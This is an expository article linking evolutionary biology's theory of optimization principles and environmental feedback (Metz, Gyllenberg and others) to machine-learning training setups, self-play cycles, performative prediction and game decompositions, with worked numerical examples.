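# Which machine learning training setups maximize a quantity? Environmental feedback and optimization principles

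## What does it mean to say that a training process maximizes something?

Engineers train a machine-learning model by repeatedly making small changes that improve its score. Natural selection is loosely similar, in that variants that leave more descendants replace those that leave fewer. People in both fields tend to say that such a process maximizes some quantity, whether fitness, accuracy or reward. This is sometimes exactly right, but in other cases no quantity exists that the process could be maximizing, even though every step is an improvement. Which case applies depends largely on whether the current winner changes the conditions under which the next contender competes.

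In a search on a fixed landscape, every possible design has a height set in advance, and the search moves to a neighbouring design only if it is higher. The search may be slow or get stuck at a local maximum, but it can never return to a design it has left, because every move increases the height. The heights also determine which of two designs would replace the other, whatever else is present.

Suppose each player in a large population can make only one throw in rock-paper-scissors, and a newcomer spreads whenever its throw beats the one that everyone else uses. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each newcomer beats what it replaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it started. No function f can increase at every replacement, because f(paper) would have to exceed f(rock), f(scissors) would have to exceed f(paper), and f(rock)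 would have to exceed f(scissors), so f(rock) would have to exceed itself.

Some animals' mating strategies also form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The biologist Barry Sinervo studied side-blotched lizards near Merced, California, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. According to Infobae's *Este diminuto reptil juega a piedra, papel o tijera* (2026), orange males fight for large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males hold no territory and mate in secret with females that the orange males are spread too thin to watch. Blue males guard only one or two females each and drive the yellow males off. Sinervo saw orange dominate for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, a later analysis using a record of one population from 1990 to 2013, confirmed the basic cycle.

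The lizards are a less tidy case than the game because geneticists have found only two gene variants behind the three colours, according to EFE's *La contexto ecológico y social son claves en la diversidad*. The third colour arises from the conditions in which a lizard lives. A loop in who beats whom also doesn't guarantee that the population will cycle forever. *The value of a prophage-borne defense system in phage–phage competition* simulated three viruses of bacteria, with immunities arranged in a circle. When bacteria that carried two of the viruses grew almost as fast as bacteria that carried one (0.81 against 0.9), the population swings died down and the types coexisted stably. The swings persisted when the figure was 0.6 instead of 0.81, and no single type won out in either case.

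### Terms from evolutionary biology

A trait is a feature that varies between individuals and that offspring can inherit, such as the age at first breeding. The resident is the type that currently makes up the population, and a mutant is a rare newcomer with a different trait. The same roles occur in machine learning, so we can use the more general terms "incumbent" for the resident and "candidate" for the mutant.

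Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, define an individual's environment as anything outside it that influences its reproduction, its death and its own effect on its surroundings. This includes other members of the species as well as weather and terrain, so the incumbent helps to set the environment that a candidate faces. This influence is called environmental feedback.

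Invasion fitness is the long-run average growth rate of a rare candidate in the environment set by the incumbent. If it is positive, the candidate can spread, though a lone mutant may die out by chance. If it is negative, the candidate disappears. The incumbent's own invasion fitness is always zero, because a population that neither vanishes nor grows without limit has a long-run average growth rate of zero.

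Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, give an example with birds that compete for nest sites. Each spring the sites are assigned at random among the surviving birds, and those without a site drop out. Birds with a site raise M young each, and a fraction p of old and young birds survives the winter. With s sites and n birds in spring, a type's numbers are multiplied each year by p(1 + M)s/n. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 sites, half the birds survive winter, and the incumbent type raises 3 young. The population settles at 200 birds, where the factor is exactly 1. A mutant that raises 4 young starts with a factor of 0.5 × 5 × 100/200 = 1.25, so it spreads. Once it has taken over, the population settles at 250 birds in spring, and the mutant's factor falls to 1. If the old type reappeared, it would shrink by a fifth each year. Selection has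 favoured the type that raises more young, but the population's growth factor is still 1, as it was before the mutant appeared.

In this model crowding hurts all types alike, so the bird that raises more young always wins. The lizards have no such constant ranking. A yellow-throated male does well among orange males and badly among blue ones. In what follows, frequency dependence means that the ranking of candidates changes with which types are present. Biologists have used the term less carefully. Heino, Metz and Kaitala (1997), in *The Enigma of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, collected definitions and found that the broad ones, read literally, cover all selection in populations whose numbers are limited. Even selection among the nest-site birds would fit them, since the better breeder's growth rate drops from positive to zero as it takes over. Other biologists reserve the term for selection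 that keeps several types in stable coexistence, which is narrower than the sense needed here.

An evolutionarily steady strategy is a trait that no mutant can invade once the whole population has it. Most of the literature uses the word "stable", but Gyllenberg and colleagues prefer "steady" because the definition does not ensure that a population starting elsewhere, even nearby, will ever reach that trait. To find such a strategy, we calculate which trait has the highest fitness in each possible environment, and which environment each trait creates when the whole population has it. We then look for a trait that has the highest fitness in the environment it creates. None of the three pure types in rock-paper-scissors meets this condition.

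### Terms from machine learning

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A loss measures how badly the model does on some data, and a gradient step changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is a score for the policy's actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. Data are on-policy when the current policy generated them, so changing the policy changes the data it learns from. For some tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down a scoring rule. Engineers instead collect human raters' comparisons of pairs of outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the raters prefer. They use its prediction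 as the reward.

When policies compete, a best response is a strategy that scores highest against a given set of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw a third of the time. An evolutionarily stable strategy is likewise a best response to the environment it creates.

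Machine learning has its own terms for the contrast between the landscape and the loop. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if, whenever policy A beats policy B and B beats C, A also beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) examines self-play, in which a policy trains against its own current version. Self-play relies on transitivity because it assumes that a policy that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. In games where that assumption fails, the paper points out, a series of local improvements can add up to no improvement at all. But the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes a proof that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden from the players, and warns that it can cycle in games with hidden information,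 such as poker.

Applying the biological terms to training is an extrapolation that Metz and colleagues did not make, but the terms fit closely. The incumbent is the current model, and the candidate is the altered model that training compares with it. The environment is everything outside the candidate that affects its score, such as the data, loss, reward function, opponents, reward model, or the rest of a population of models. Learning to label a fixed set of photographs does not change the photographs, whereas in self-play the current policy is the opponent its successor will face, so changing the policy changes the environment.

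### How biologists came to ask the question

Life-history biology studies how organisms divide their lives between growing, breeding and staying alive. Biologists in this field often predicted the outcome of evolution by maximizing either r, the rate at which a population of that type of organism would grow, or R0, the mean number of offspring over a lifetime. They seldom said how the population affects its own environment. This led to the odd pair of claims that selection maximizes R0 and that R0 always equals 1 because crowding limits population size.

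Metz and colleagues trace the confusion to notation that omits the environment. Fitness depends on both the type and the environment, and the paradox disappears once the formula includes both. The incumbent's R0 equals 1 in the environment it has created, but the R0 that selection might maximize is compared across all types in the same environment. Although Metz and colleagues presumed that most of their colleagues knew this, they asked around and found little awareness of it among experimenters and only a vague awareness even among theorists. They guessed that this was because researchers get more credit for positive predictions than for pointing out the limits of those predictions.

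Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, had already shown that what is maximized can depend on the missing information. They gave three conditions under which the steady strategy maximizes a fairly simple function. Depending on how crowding limits growth, that function can be r, R0, or one of many others. They illustrated this with the best age at maturity for a hypothetical organism.

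Metz and colleagues analyzed a similar case in 1996. Juveniles mature at age T, and adults breed at the rate T − 1, so those that mature later are more fertile. Juveniles and adults each have their own constant death rate. What selection maximizes depends on which of six effects crowding has. If crowding adds the same amount to both death rates, selection maximizes r. If it raises only adult deaths, cuts the birth rate by some factor, or delays maturity by a fixed time, selection maximizes R0. If it multiplies the length of the juvenile period by some factor, or raises only juvenile deaths, selection maximizes the logarithm of the ratio of birth rate to adult death rate, divided by T.

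The choice of formula changes the prediction. Suppose that, without crowding, the death rate is 0.25 for juveniles and 0.5 for adults (values chosen here for illustration; the formulas are from Metz and colleagues). The steady age at maturity, also measured without crowding, is then about 3.6 if r is the right quantity, 5 if R0 is, and 3.2 under the remaining formula. The uncrowded organism is the same in all three cases, which differ only in the point at which crowding affects it.

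Claims that evolution maximizes something usually rest on the hidden assumption that the fitness landscape stays constant, according to *When does evolution Optimise?*, a set of lecture slides by Metz, Mylius and Diekmann. Their papers replace this assumption with a weaker, necessary and sufficient condition that the environment acts, in effect, through a single number. *When does evolution optimize?* (2008) concludes that pure optimization works only when the feedback is of a particularly simple kind. In 1996 they more bluntly attributed the frequency of optimization principles in published models to the way biologists set up their models.

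This leaves the puzzle of why the habit of maximizing had worked rather well. Gyllenberg and colleagues have an explanation that seems right. A steady strategy has the highest invasion fitness in the environment that it sets. A biologist who measures conditions in the field and asks which trait does best under them will therefore often get the right answer, because the measurements supply the environment, which the theory left out. The method is little help in predicting what would happen under a new fishing regime or a warmer climate, because the environment will then change along with the trait.

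### Three claims in one phrase

"Training maximizes Q", where Q is some quantity, can thus mean several things, and it helps to give them names.

The ranking claim is about the process: whenever two candidates compete, the one with more Q wins, whatever else is present. Biologists call Q an optimization principle if it depends only on the trait and maximizing it gives the outcome of selection under any constraint on the available traits. This condition is demanding because a constraint may leave only two types, so the type with more Q must win in every possible pair. The number of young meets this condition for the nest-site birds, but no quantity can meet it for rock-paper-scissors.

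The endpoint claim is that the final model maximizes Q. A search that ranks candidates strictly by Q can still fall short of this if it stops at a lower local maximum or runs out of time or compute. The claim can also be true but uninformative. Gyllenberg and colleagues observe that some function always peaks at the steady strategies, since anyone can calculate the outcome first and then construct a function that is highest there.

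The pursuit claim is that the trained system itself selects actions for their effect on Q, and would continue to do so in unfamiliar conditions where raising Q requires different actions. In the nest-site model, the birds that raise more young take over, so the ranking claim is true of them, and the endpoint claim is true once the best available breeder has spread. The pursuit claim may still be false, because the equations include only how many young each bird raises. They apply equally to a bird that plans to raise many young and to one that simply brings food whenever it sees an open beak.

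## When does selection maximize a quantity, and why does one dimension matter?

The ranking claim is true only if there is an optimization principle, which we can write as a function φ of the trait. Gyllenberg and colleagues require φ to give the right outcome under any constraint on the available traits. One such constraint might be that no bird can both lay many eggs and live for decades. Biologists usually derive φ from a model of the population and then ask how the outcome depends on trade-offs like this one. This method works only if φ stays the same when the trade-off changes.

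The words "under any constraint" keep the definition from being trivial. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, dynamite, that beat the other three. Nothing can invade a population that throws dynamite, so any function highest at dynamite predicts the right outcome. But if dynamite is banned, the other three throws go back to replacing each other in a cycle, and the function no longer predicts the outcome.

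Since a constraint may leave only two types, φ must rank every pair correctly. Let s(Y|X) be the invasion fitness of candidate Y when X is the incumbent. Then s(Y|X) must have the same sign as φ(Y) − φ(X), and be zero exactly when the two values of φ are equal. Only the sign of s matters, so φ carries no information about how fast a candidate spreads. Doubling φ or taking its exponential preserves the ranking and so gives an equally good principle. Metz and colleagues proved that any two principles for the same model rank all the types identically.

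### Testing pairs and triples

In mutual invasion, a rare Y can spread among X, and a rare X can spread among Y. This might happen with a bird that eats seeds and a bird that eats insects, since each finds plenty of its own food in a population of the other. No optimization principle φ can exist in this case, because the first invasion requires φ(Y) > φ(X) and the second requires φ(X) > φ(Y).

Mutual exclusion also rules out an optimization principle. If everyone in a country drives on the right, a lone driver on the left does badly, and the reverse is true where everyone drives on the left, so whichever convention arrives first stays. A principle would have to rank each type below the other, which is impossible. It therefore requires that Y can invade X if and only if X shrinks when it is rare among Y. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this property sign-antisymmetry.

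A triple can rule out an optimization principle even when each of its pairs is consistent with one. Rock-paper-scissors is the obvious case, but a cycle with only one victory is enough. Suppose X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and X can invade Z. The ties require φ(X) = φ(Y) = φ(Z), but the victory requires φ(X) > φ(Z), so no optimization principle exists. Such a triple is called a weak rock-paper-scissors cycle.

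An optimization principle fairly clearly requires sign-antisymmetry and the absence of weak cycles. Gyllenberg and Service (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*, proved that these conditions are also sufficient under two mild assumptions. The first is that some infinite list of traits comes arbitrarily close to every possible trait, which holds when a few real numbers can describe each trait. The second is that s(Y|X) changes continuously when one trait varies and the other stays fixed.

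The proof starts by ranking Y at least as high as X whenever s(Y|X) is zero or more. This ranks every pair because there is no mutual exclusion, and the pairwise rankings fit together into a single ranking, possibly with ties, because there are no weak cycles. We then assign numbers to the positions in this ranking. With finitely many types, we can count up from the bottom. With a continuum of types, we can place the traits on the list on the number line one at a time, each above those it beats and below those that beat it. There is always room because there is another number between any two. The mathematician Georg Cantor used this method to study orderings in general, and Gyllenberg and Service adapted it. Continuity then determines the positions of the remaining traits.

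Without continuity, it may be impossible to represent a table by giving each animal a single number, even if the table has no cycles. Suppose the larger of two animals always wins, and speed matters only if they are exactly the same size. This rule creates no cycles, but each size would need its own interval of numbers to hold all the speeds. There are uncountably many sizes, and the number line has room for only countably many intervals that don't overlap. The theorem's continuity assumption rules out this case because s jumps as one animal's size passes the other's.

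When the trait is a single number, biologists can check for a principle by eye. They plot the incumbent's trait along one axis and the candidate's along the other, and shade the points where the candidate can invade. For a principle to exist, the plot must be sign-antisymmetric, and there must be no two incumbents P and Q and two candidates V and W such that V can invade P but not Q, while W can invade Q but not P. Otherwise we would need φ(V) > φ(P) > φ(W) > φ(Q) > φ(V), which is impossible even if we allow ties between a candidate and the incumbent it can invade.

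In every model with an optimization principle that Gyllenberg and colleagues had encountered, coexisting types have the same value of φ. A successful invader therefore replaces the incumbent and raises φ, at least in organisms that reproduce clonally or carry one copy of each gene. In organisms that carry two copies of each gene, such as humans, a mutant gene may spread at first and then stall, because individuals with one copy of the mutant gene do well but those with two do worse.

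### Why the environment must act through one number

So far the environment has been hidden inside s. Let ρ(X|E) be the long-run growth rate of type X in environment E, and let E(X) be the environment that X creates when it is the incumbent. Then s(Y|X) is just ρ(Y|E(X)), and ρ(X|E(X)) is zero. Metz and colleagues showed that an optimization principle exists if and only if we can find functions φ and ψ such that

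sign ρ(X|E) = sign(φ(X) + ψ(E)), with φ(X) = −ψ(E(X)).

"Sign" means positive, negative or zero. ψ(E) measures how good the environment is, and φ(X) measures how well the type copes with a bad one. A type grows if their sum is positive, so X neither grows nor shrinks when the environment's quality is −φ(X). The second equation means that X, as the incumbent, brings the environment to this same quality, because it multiplies until conditions are so bad that it can no longer grow.

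The environment may have thousands of features, but if the formula holds, ψ captures all their effects on which types grow, and a higher ψ is better for every type. Metz and colleagues describe this as the environment acting "effectively" in a one-dimensional monotone way. The condition is less strict than it sounds because "effectively" limits it to the sign of the growth rate and to environments that some incumbent could create.

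*Derivation of the “ecological” necessary and sufficient conditions* proves the theorem in a few lines. Suppose a principle φ exists. Every environment we care about is E(X) for some incumbent X, so we can define its quality by ψ(E(X)) = −φ(X). A candidate Y can invade X exactly when φ(Y) − φ(X) is positive. This difference equals φ(Y) + ψ(E(X)), so the formula holds.

Conversely, suppose we know only that one number ψ(E) determines whether each type grows, and that a higher ψ is better for all of them. Each type then has a break-even value of ψ. For type X this value must be ψ(E(X)), because X's growth rate is zero in the environment it creates. If we define φ(X) = −ψ(E(X)), then X grows exactly when φ(X) + ψ(E) is positive. So a condition on the environment alone is enough to rank the traits.

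Selection therefore also makes the environment worse. If Y replaces X, then φ(Y) > φ(X), so ψ(E(Y)) is lower than ψ(E(X)). This continues until no available type can survive in a worse environment. Selection thus drives ψ to its lowest attainable value, which makes ψ a pessimization principle. Metz and colleagues also called it a "Verelendungs" principle, from the German for immiseration.

The nest-site birds show this on a small scale. When the birds that raise 4 young took over, each bird's chance of a site fell from 50% to 40%. They won because they could keep their numbers steady at those odds and the old type couldn't. A population in which crowding adds the same death rate for everyone shows it more starkly. Selection there maximizes r, and therefore also maximizes the average death rate from crowding.

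### A worked example

Metz and colleagues consider a population that can fluctuate from year to year, even chaotically. Each year a type's numbers are multiplied by a·f(E)^b. Here E is the total crowding, and f(E) falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding rises. The number a is the growth factor when there is no crowding, and b is the type's sensitivity to crowding. Taking logarithms and averaging over many years gives

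ρ = ln a + bψ(E),

where ψ(E) is the long-run average of ln f(E). It is zero in an empty environment and negative in a crowded one. Setting ρ to zero shows that an incumbent drives ψ to −ln(a)/b, so the optimization principle is ln(a)/b.

In a made-up example, a hardy type has ln a = 2 and b = 1, and a fast type has ln a = 3 and b = 2. The principle gives 2 for the hardy type and 1.5 for the fast one, so the hardy type should win. The table shows whether this holds in the environment that each type creates, with two other environments for comparison.

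| Environment | ψ | Growth rate of hardy type | Growth rate of fast type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Set by a weak third type (ln a = 0.5, b = 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Set by the fast type | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set by the hardy type | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The hardy type spreads when introduced into an established population of the fast type, while the fast type dies out when introduced into an established population of the hardy type. But the fast type grows faster in an empty environment, and would also spread faster if both arrived together in a population of the third type, so ranking the two by early growth would give the wrong winner. The principle concerns only which type can replace which, and that doesn't change with the environment, although the ranking by growth rate does.

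Each type also has a third number, c, for how much each individual adds to the crowding, but c doesn't appear in the principle. A type whose members add more to the crowding simply levels off at a smaller population.

Gyllenberg and colleagues used the same model to ask whether selection leads to chaos. They set f(E) = 1/(1 + E), a standard choice in studies of chaotic populations, and assumed that a type can raise a only by raising b. With a reasonable trade-off of this kind, ln(a)/b is generally highest for a type whose population settles at a steady size. Selection then leads away from chaos, although stability itself gives no type an advantage.

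### A popular quantity can be the wrong one

Gyllenberg and colleagues note that epidemiologists once treated it almost as dogma that disease strains evolve to maximize R0, which in that field means the number of people or animals that one case infects in an otherwise uninfected population. Whether strains do so depends on what limits the hosts. If crowding lowers the hosts' birth rate, a model of this kind has an optimization principle equivalent to maximizing R0. If healthy hosts start fights that kill other hosts, including infected ones, the model still has an optimization principle, but selection no longer maximizes R0.

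To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let S be the density of healthy hosts. Each infected host causes βS new infections per unit of time, and dies at a rate S from fights plus m from other causes. A strain grows if βS is greater than m + S, so it breaks even at S = m/(β − 1). The strain that can survive on the fewest healthy hosts wins. Strain A has β = 2 and m = 1, and breaks even at S = 1. Strain B has β = 4 and m = 4, and breaks even at about 1.33. If S is 10 without the disease, R0 is about 1.8 for A and 2.9 for B. B has the higher R0, but A replaces it, because R0 measures success when healthy hosts are plentiful, and the strains compete after the incumbent has made them scarce.

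### One number is not enough by itself

Unless a higher ψ is better for every type, there may be no optimization principle even when the environment is a single number. Suppose one type grows at the rate 1 − E and another at E − 0.5, where E is the environment. Raising E hurts the first type and helps the second. Alone, the first type settles at E = 1, where the second grows at 0.5. The second settles at E = 0.5, where the first grows at 0.5. Each can invade the other, so there is no optimization principle.

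This pair is enough to show that one dimension without monotonicity doesn't guarantee an optimization principle, but it isn't a complete model of a community. The two growth rates add up to 0.5 whatever E is, so if both types are present, the product of their numbers grows forever. A realistic model would need something else to limit them, which would introduce a second environmental variable.

Mutual exclusion can arise in the same way. In another of the disease models, aggression rises with the density of healthy hosts, so deaths from fights increase with S². More healthy hosts help a strain by giving it more hosts to infect, but beyond a certain density they harm it. Gyllenberg and colleagues classify this feedback as one-dimensional but not monotone.

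Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strain C grows at the rate 3S − 2 − S² and strain D at the rate 6.5S − 10 − S², and that S is 3 without the disease. If a large enough outbreak establishes C, C holds S at 1, where D shrinks at a rate of 4.5. If D is established first, it holds S at 2.5, where C shrinks at a rate of 0.75. Whichever strain is established first therefore keeps the other out.

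### How many types can coexist?

Meszéna and Metz (1999), in *Species diversity and population regulation*, define the feedback dimension as the smallest number of scalars, calculated smoothly from the environment, that determine whether each type grows or shrinks. A higher value of a scalar need not be better for every type. Meszéna and Metz also show that, barring coincidences, the number of types that coexist can't exceed the feedback dimension.

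The argument is based on counting equations and unknowns. If several types persist together, each must have a long-run average growth rate of zero. Meszéna and Metz calculate that if a species has existed for 10,000 years and its final numbers are within a factor of 100 of its initial numbers, its average growth rate was within 0.00046 per year of zero. K coexisting types therefore give K equations, and the unknowns are the N environmental variables that the types affect. If K is greater than N, the equations have no solution except by coincidence. Variables that the types don't affect, such as the weather, aren't unknowns, because they can't adjust to make the growth rates zero.

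*Adaptive dynamics of saturated polymorphisms* (Kisdi and Geritz, 2016) studies an example in which the environment has two dimensions. Strains of a disease need healthy hosts to infect, and lose infected hosts to predators. The strains differ in how easily they spread and in how much they expose their hosts to predators. When two strains coexist, their two zero-growth equations fix the densities of healthy hosts and predators. A third strain could coexist with them only if it also had zero growth at exactly those densities, which would be a coincidence. This bound on the number of coexisting strains still holds if populations fluctuate, as long as we count the extra environmental variables that the fluctuations introduce.

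Those extra variables can be easy to miss. Meszéna and Metz describe two types that respond only to their combined population size. In a constant environment, the type that can sustain the larger population wins. Suppose this type is sensitive to outside disturbances, which make its numbers swing, and the swings reduce its average growth. The other type is immune to both the disturbances and the swings. When the immune type is established, the population is steady and the sensitive type can invade. When the sensitive type is established, the swings can keep its average numbers low enough for the immune type to invade. The combined population size affects the types through both its average and its variance, so the feedback has two dimensions even though there is only one population size.

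The dimension also depends on which types we compare, not just on their habitat. For example, suppose plants grow in separate patches and draw on a shared pool of seeds. If the types differ only in how many seeds they produce, the size of the pool is the only feedback variable. If they differ in how well their seedlings compete within a patch, each patch contributes its own variable.

The bound is only an upper limit, so more dimensions don't guarantee that more types will coexist. But with more dimensions, different incumbents can favour different candidates, as with the seed-eating and insect-eating birds. Kisdi and Geritz confirm that a single feedback variable gives an optimization model if growth rates also all increase with it or all decrease with it.

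### How special are optimization principles?

One easy way to build a model with an optimization principle is to let the trait and the environment affect different stages of life. If the trait affects only juveniles and crowding affects only adults, the lifetime number of offspring is the product of a factor that depends on the trait and a factor that depends on the environment. Changing the environment then multiplies every type's offspring by the same amount, so the ranking of the types stays the same. Rueffler et al. classify more complicated life cycles by whether they allow a principle, and by which one. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) still consider it unclear how the general mathematical conditions translate into biology.

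A small change to the model can eliminate the optimization principle. Gyllenberg and colleagues analyze a plant whose germination probability can evolve. For any given seed survival rates and amount of bare ground, they can write down a function that the best germination strategy maximizes. This function is an optimization principle only if the plants' strategy doesn't affect seed survival or bare ground. Otherwise the function changes as the strategy evolves, and we again have to search for a steady strategy.

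Even when selection maximizes a quantity, knowing that quantity may not be enough to predict how a trait varies in the wild. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes*, return to organisms that gain fertility by maturing later, and ask how age at maturity should vary with adult death rates. Organisms with higher adult death rates should mature earlier if crowding lengthens the juvenile period, but later if crowding kills more juveniles. Selection maximizes the same function of age at maturity in both cases, so a field biologist who knew that function, but not how crowding acts, couldn't predict even the direction of the relationship.

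Gyllenberg and colleagues call optimization principles "highly nongeneric" from a mathematical point of view, meaning that a typical fitness function won't have one. An optimization principle requires any two types that tie to have the same record of wins, losses and ties against every other type, and a slight change to the fitness function will usually break this match. Models with an optimization principle are still common, especially in textbooks, and Gyllenberg and colleagues, like Metz and colleagues, attribute this to modellers' simplifications. "Nongeneric" describes the range of possible models, and Gyllenberg and colleagues don't survey how often natural populations come close to having a principle.

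## How can the feedback dimension of a training setup be defined and tested?

Biologists defined the feedback dimension for populations of organisms, so applying it to training runs is an extrapolation. Let θ stand for the parameters of the incumbent and θ′ for those of a candidate. E(θ) is the environment while θ is the current model, and R(θ′, E) is the score that θ′ gets in environment E. The counterpart of invasion fitness is then

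s(θ′|θ) = R(θ′, E(θ)) − R(θ, E(θ)).

The candidate replaces the incumbent if s is positive. Subtracting the incumbent's own score makes s(θ|θ) zero, as in the biological case.

The feedback dimension of a training setup is the smallest number of scalars, calculated smoothly from θ, that determine the sign of s(θ′|θ) for every candidate θ′. Without the smoothness requirement, one scalar would always be enough, because we can pack a list of numbers into a single number by interleaving their digits.

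If the score is a fixed objective J, such as accuracy on a fixed set of photographs, then s(θ′|θ) = J(θ′) − J(θ). The incumbent affects the comparison only through its own score, J(θ), so two incumbents with the same score can be replaced by the same candidates, even if their parameters are very different. The feedback dimension is therefore one rather than zero, even though the photographs never change. This fits the formula of Metz and colleagues, with J as the optimization principle φ and −J(θ) as the quality ψ of the environment.

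### Whose environment does the candidate face?

Imagine a café that publishes a forecast of its queue at noon. Customers stay away when the forecast is long, so a forecast of θ people produces a queue of 12 − θ. The café prefers whichever forecast has the smaller error. (The numbers are invented, but machine-learning researchers study such cases, where predictions change what they predict, as performative prediction.)

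The café could compare forecasts using the queue that the incumbent forecast produced. When the incumbent is 2, the queue is 10, so a forecast of 10 would have been exactly right and replaces it. When the incumbent is 10, the queue is 2, so a forecast of 2 replaces it for the same reason. Because each forecast can replace the other, there is no optimization principle.

Alternatively, the café could try each candidate for a day and measure the queue it produces. The forecasts of 2 and 10 are then both wrong by 8, and a forecast of 6 is exactly right. The score depends only on the candidate, so it is a fixed objective, and the incumbent only determines the score a candidate has to beat.

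We should therefore ask whether each training setup scores the candidate in the environment that the incumbent produced or in one remade for the candidate. If the environment is completely remade, the score is R(θ′, E(θ′)), which depends only on θ′. The remaking is incomplete if, for example, customers remember last week's forecasts, because the incumbent then still affects the queue on the day of the candidate's trial.

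### Three tests

The ranking test checks directly for an optimization principle. Given saved copies of a model from different points in training, an engineer could recreate the environment that each copy created, score all the other copies in it, and record which ones win. According to Gyllenberg and Service's theorem, if there is an optimization principle, the resulting table contains no mutual invasion, no mutual exclusion and no rock-paper-scissors cycle, including the weak kind with ties, so one clear failure rules out a principle. A table without failures doesn't prove that there is one, because the copies are only a sample. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player that seems worse may belong to a cycle we have only partly observed, just as someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better.

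The test is easier for symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. In self-play on such a game, s(θ′|θ) = −s(θ|θ′). This rules out mutual invasion and mutual exclusion, so we only need to look for cycles.

Most training moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises s fastest, rather than comparing whole models. This gives an update u(θ) for every θ. The gradient test checks whether u is a gradient field, meaning that u is everywhere the slope of one function. We compute the Jacobian of u, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the update to parameter i changes as we vary parameter j. If u is the slope of a smooth function, this table is symmetric, because differentiating by parameter i and then by j gives the same result as the opposite order. Conversely, if the table is symmetric everywhere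 and the set of allowed parameters has no holes, u is the slope of some function.

The climbing test is weaker. It requires only that some function rise along every update, even if the update doesn't follow the function's steepest slope. Every gradient field passes. No such function exists if the updates lead round a closed loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, because it would have to rise all the way round and still return to its starting value.

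These tests are connected if the setup has a smooth optimization principle φ. Wherever φ isn't flat, any small step that raises φ leads to a candidate that beats the incumbent, so the step can't lower s. If the update pointed in any direction other than the gradient of φ, some small steps would raise φ but lower s. The update must therefore be the gradient of φ multiplied by a nonnegative factor, so φ rises along every small nonzero update.

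This factor can vary with the parameters, and then the update usually isn't a gradient field. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, where b is positive and s = b(a′ − a). A higher a is always favored, so a is an optimization principle. The update to (a, b) is (b, 0). The update to a depends on b, but the update to b doesn't depend on a, so the Jacobian isn't symmetric. An optimizer that rescales its steps can cause the same failure even when the objective is fixed, and some standard reinforcement-learning updates fail the gradient test even when the reward is fixed.

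A setup can also pass the gradient test and fail the ranking test. With only one parameter, the Jacobian has a single entry, so it is always symmetric. Suppose the café adjusts its forecast in small steps to reduce the squared error against the latest queue. The update is proportional to 24 − 4θ, which is the slope of −2(θ − 6)², so the forecast settles at 6. Yet forecasts of 5 and 7 can each invade the other, so this function doesn't determine which forecast replaces which. The function can also fail to rise if the steps are large. A café that starts at 2 and always uses the latest queue as its next forecast will keep alternating between 2 and 10.

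### Potential games

Game theorists have a version of the gradient test. In a potential game, when any player switches strategy, that player's gain equals the change in a single function of all the players' choices. *Decompositions of two player games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2011) derives a test for symmetric games with finitely many strategies. For any three strategies k, l and m, the test adds the gains from three switches: from k to l when the opponent plays m, from m to k when the opponent plays l, and from l to m when the opponent plays k. The game is a potential game if and only if this sum is zero for every choice of three strategies.

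Rock-paper-scissors fails the check. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a player gains 2 by switching from paper to rock against scissors, from scissors to paper against rock, or from rock to scissors against paper, and these three gains sum to 6. Hwang and Rey-Bellet also proved that every symmetric game of this kind is a potential game plus a combination of rock-paper-scissors games, each played with three of the strategies. They expect a game with only a small rock-paper-scissors component to behave much like a potential game.

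But a potential game may have no optimization principle. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. They always get the same payoff, so that payoff serves as the potential. But as we saw earlier, whichever convention arrives first excludes the other, which can't happen under an optimization principle. The potential depends on both drivers' choices, whereas an optimization principle has to be a function of one type alone. As in the café's case, the gradient test is too easy to pass because the share of drivers who keep to the right is a single number.

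### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. If p(v,w) is the payoff to player v against opponent w, then

p(v,w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v,w).

The rating f(v) is v's average payoff against all opponents, and c(v,w) is what remains, which averages to zero for every player. If c is zero everywhere, beating an opponent just means having a higher f, as with a fixed objective. The paper calls only these games transitive, which is narrower than requiring one score to determine who beats whom. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) uses the clearer term "perfectly transitive" and shows that if neither the direction nor the size of a player's best improvement depends on the opponent, the game must be perfectly transitive.

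A game can have an optimization principle even when its cyclic part is not zero. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, always by 1, so the order of strength is obvious. If we count a tie against oneself, the average payoffs are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C. Used as ratings, these averages predict that A beats B by 2/3, B beats C by 2/3 and A beats C by 4/3. The cyclic part is the difference between the actual and predicted payoffs, which is 1/3 for A against B, B against C, and C against A. This is a small game of rock-paper-scissors, although the original game has no cycle.

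The transitive part can be misleading too, because it depends on which opponents we average over. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second, identical copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors. Rock's average payoff is then 1/4, paper's is −1/4 and scissors' is 0, so rock has the highest rating even though paper still beats it.

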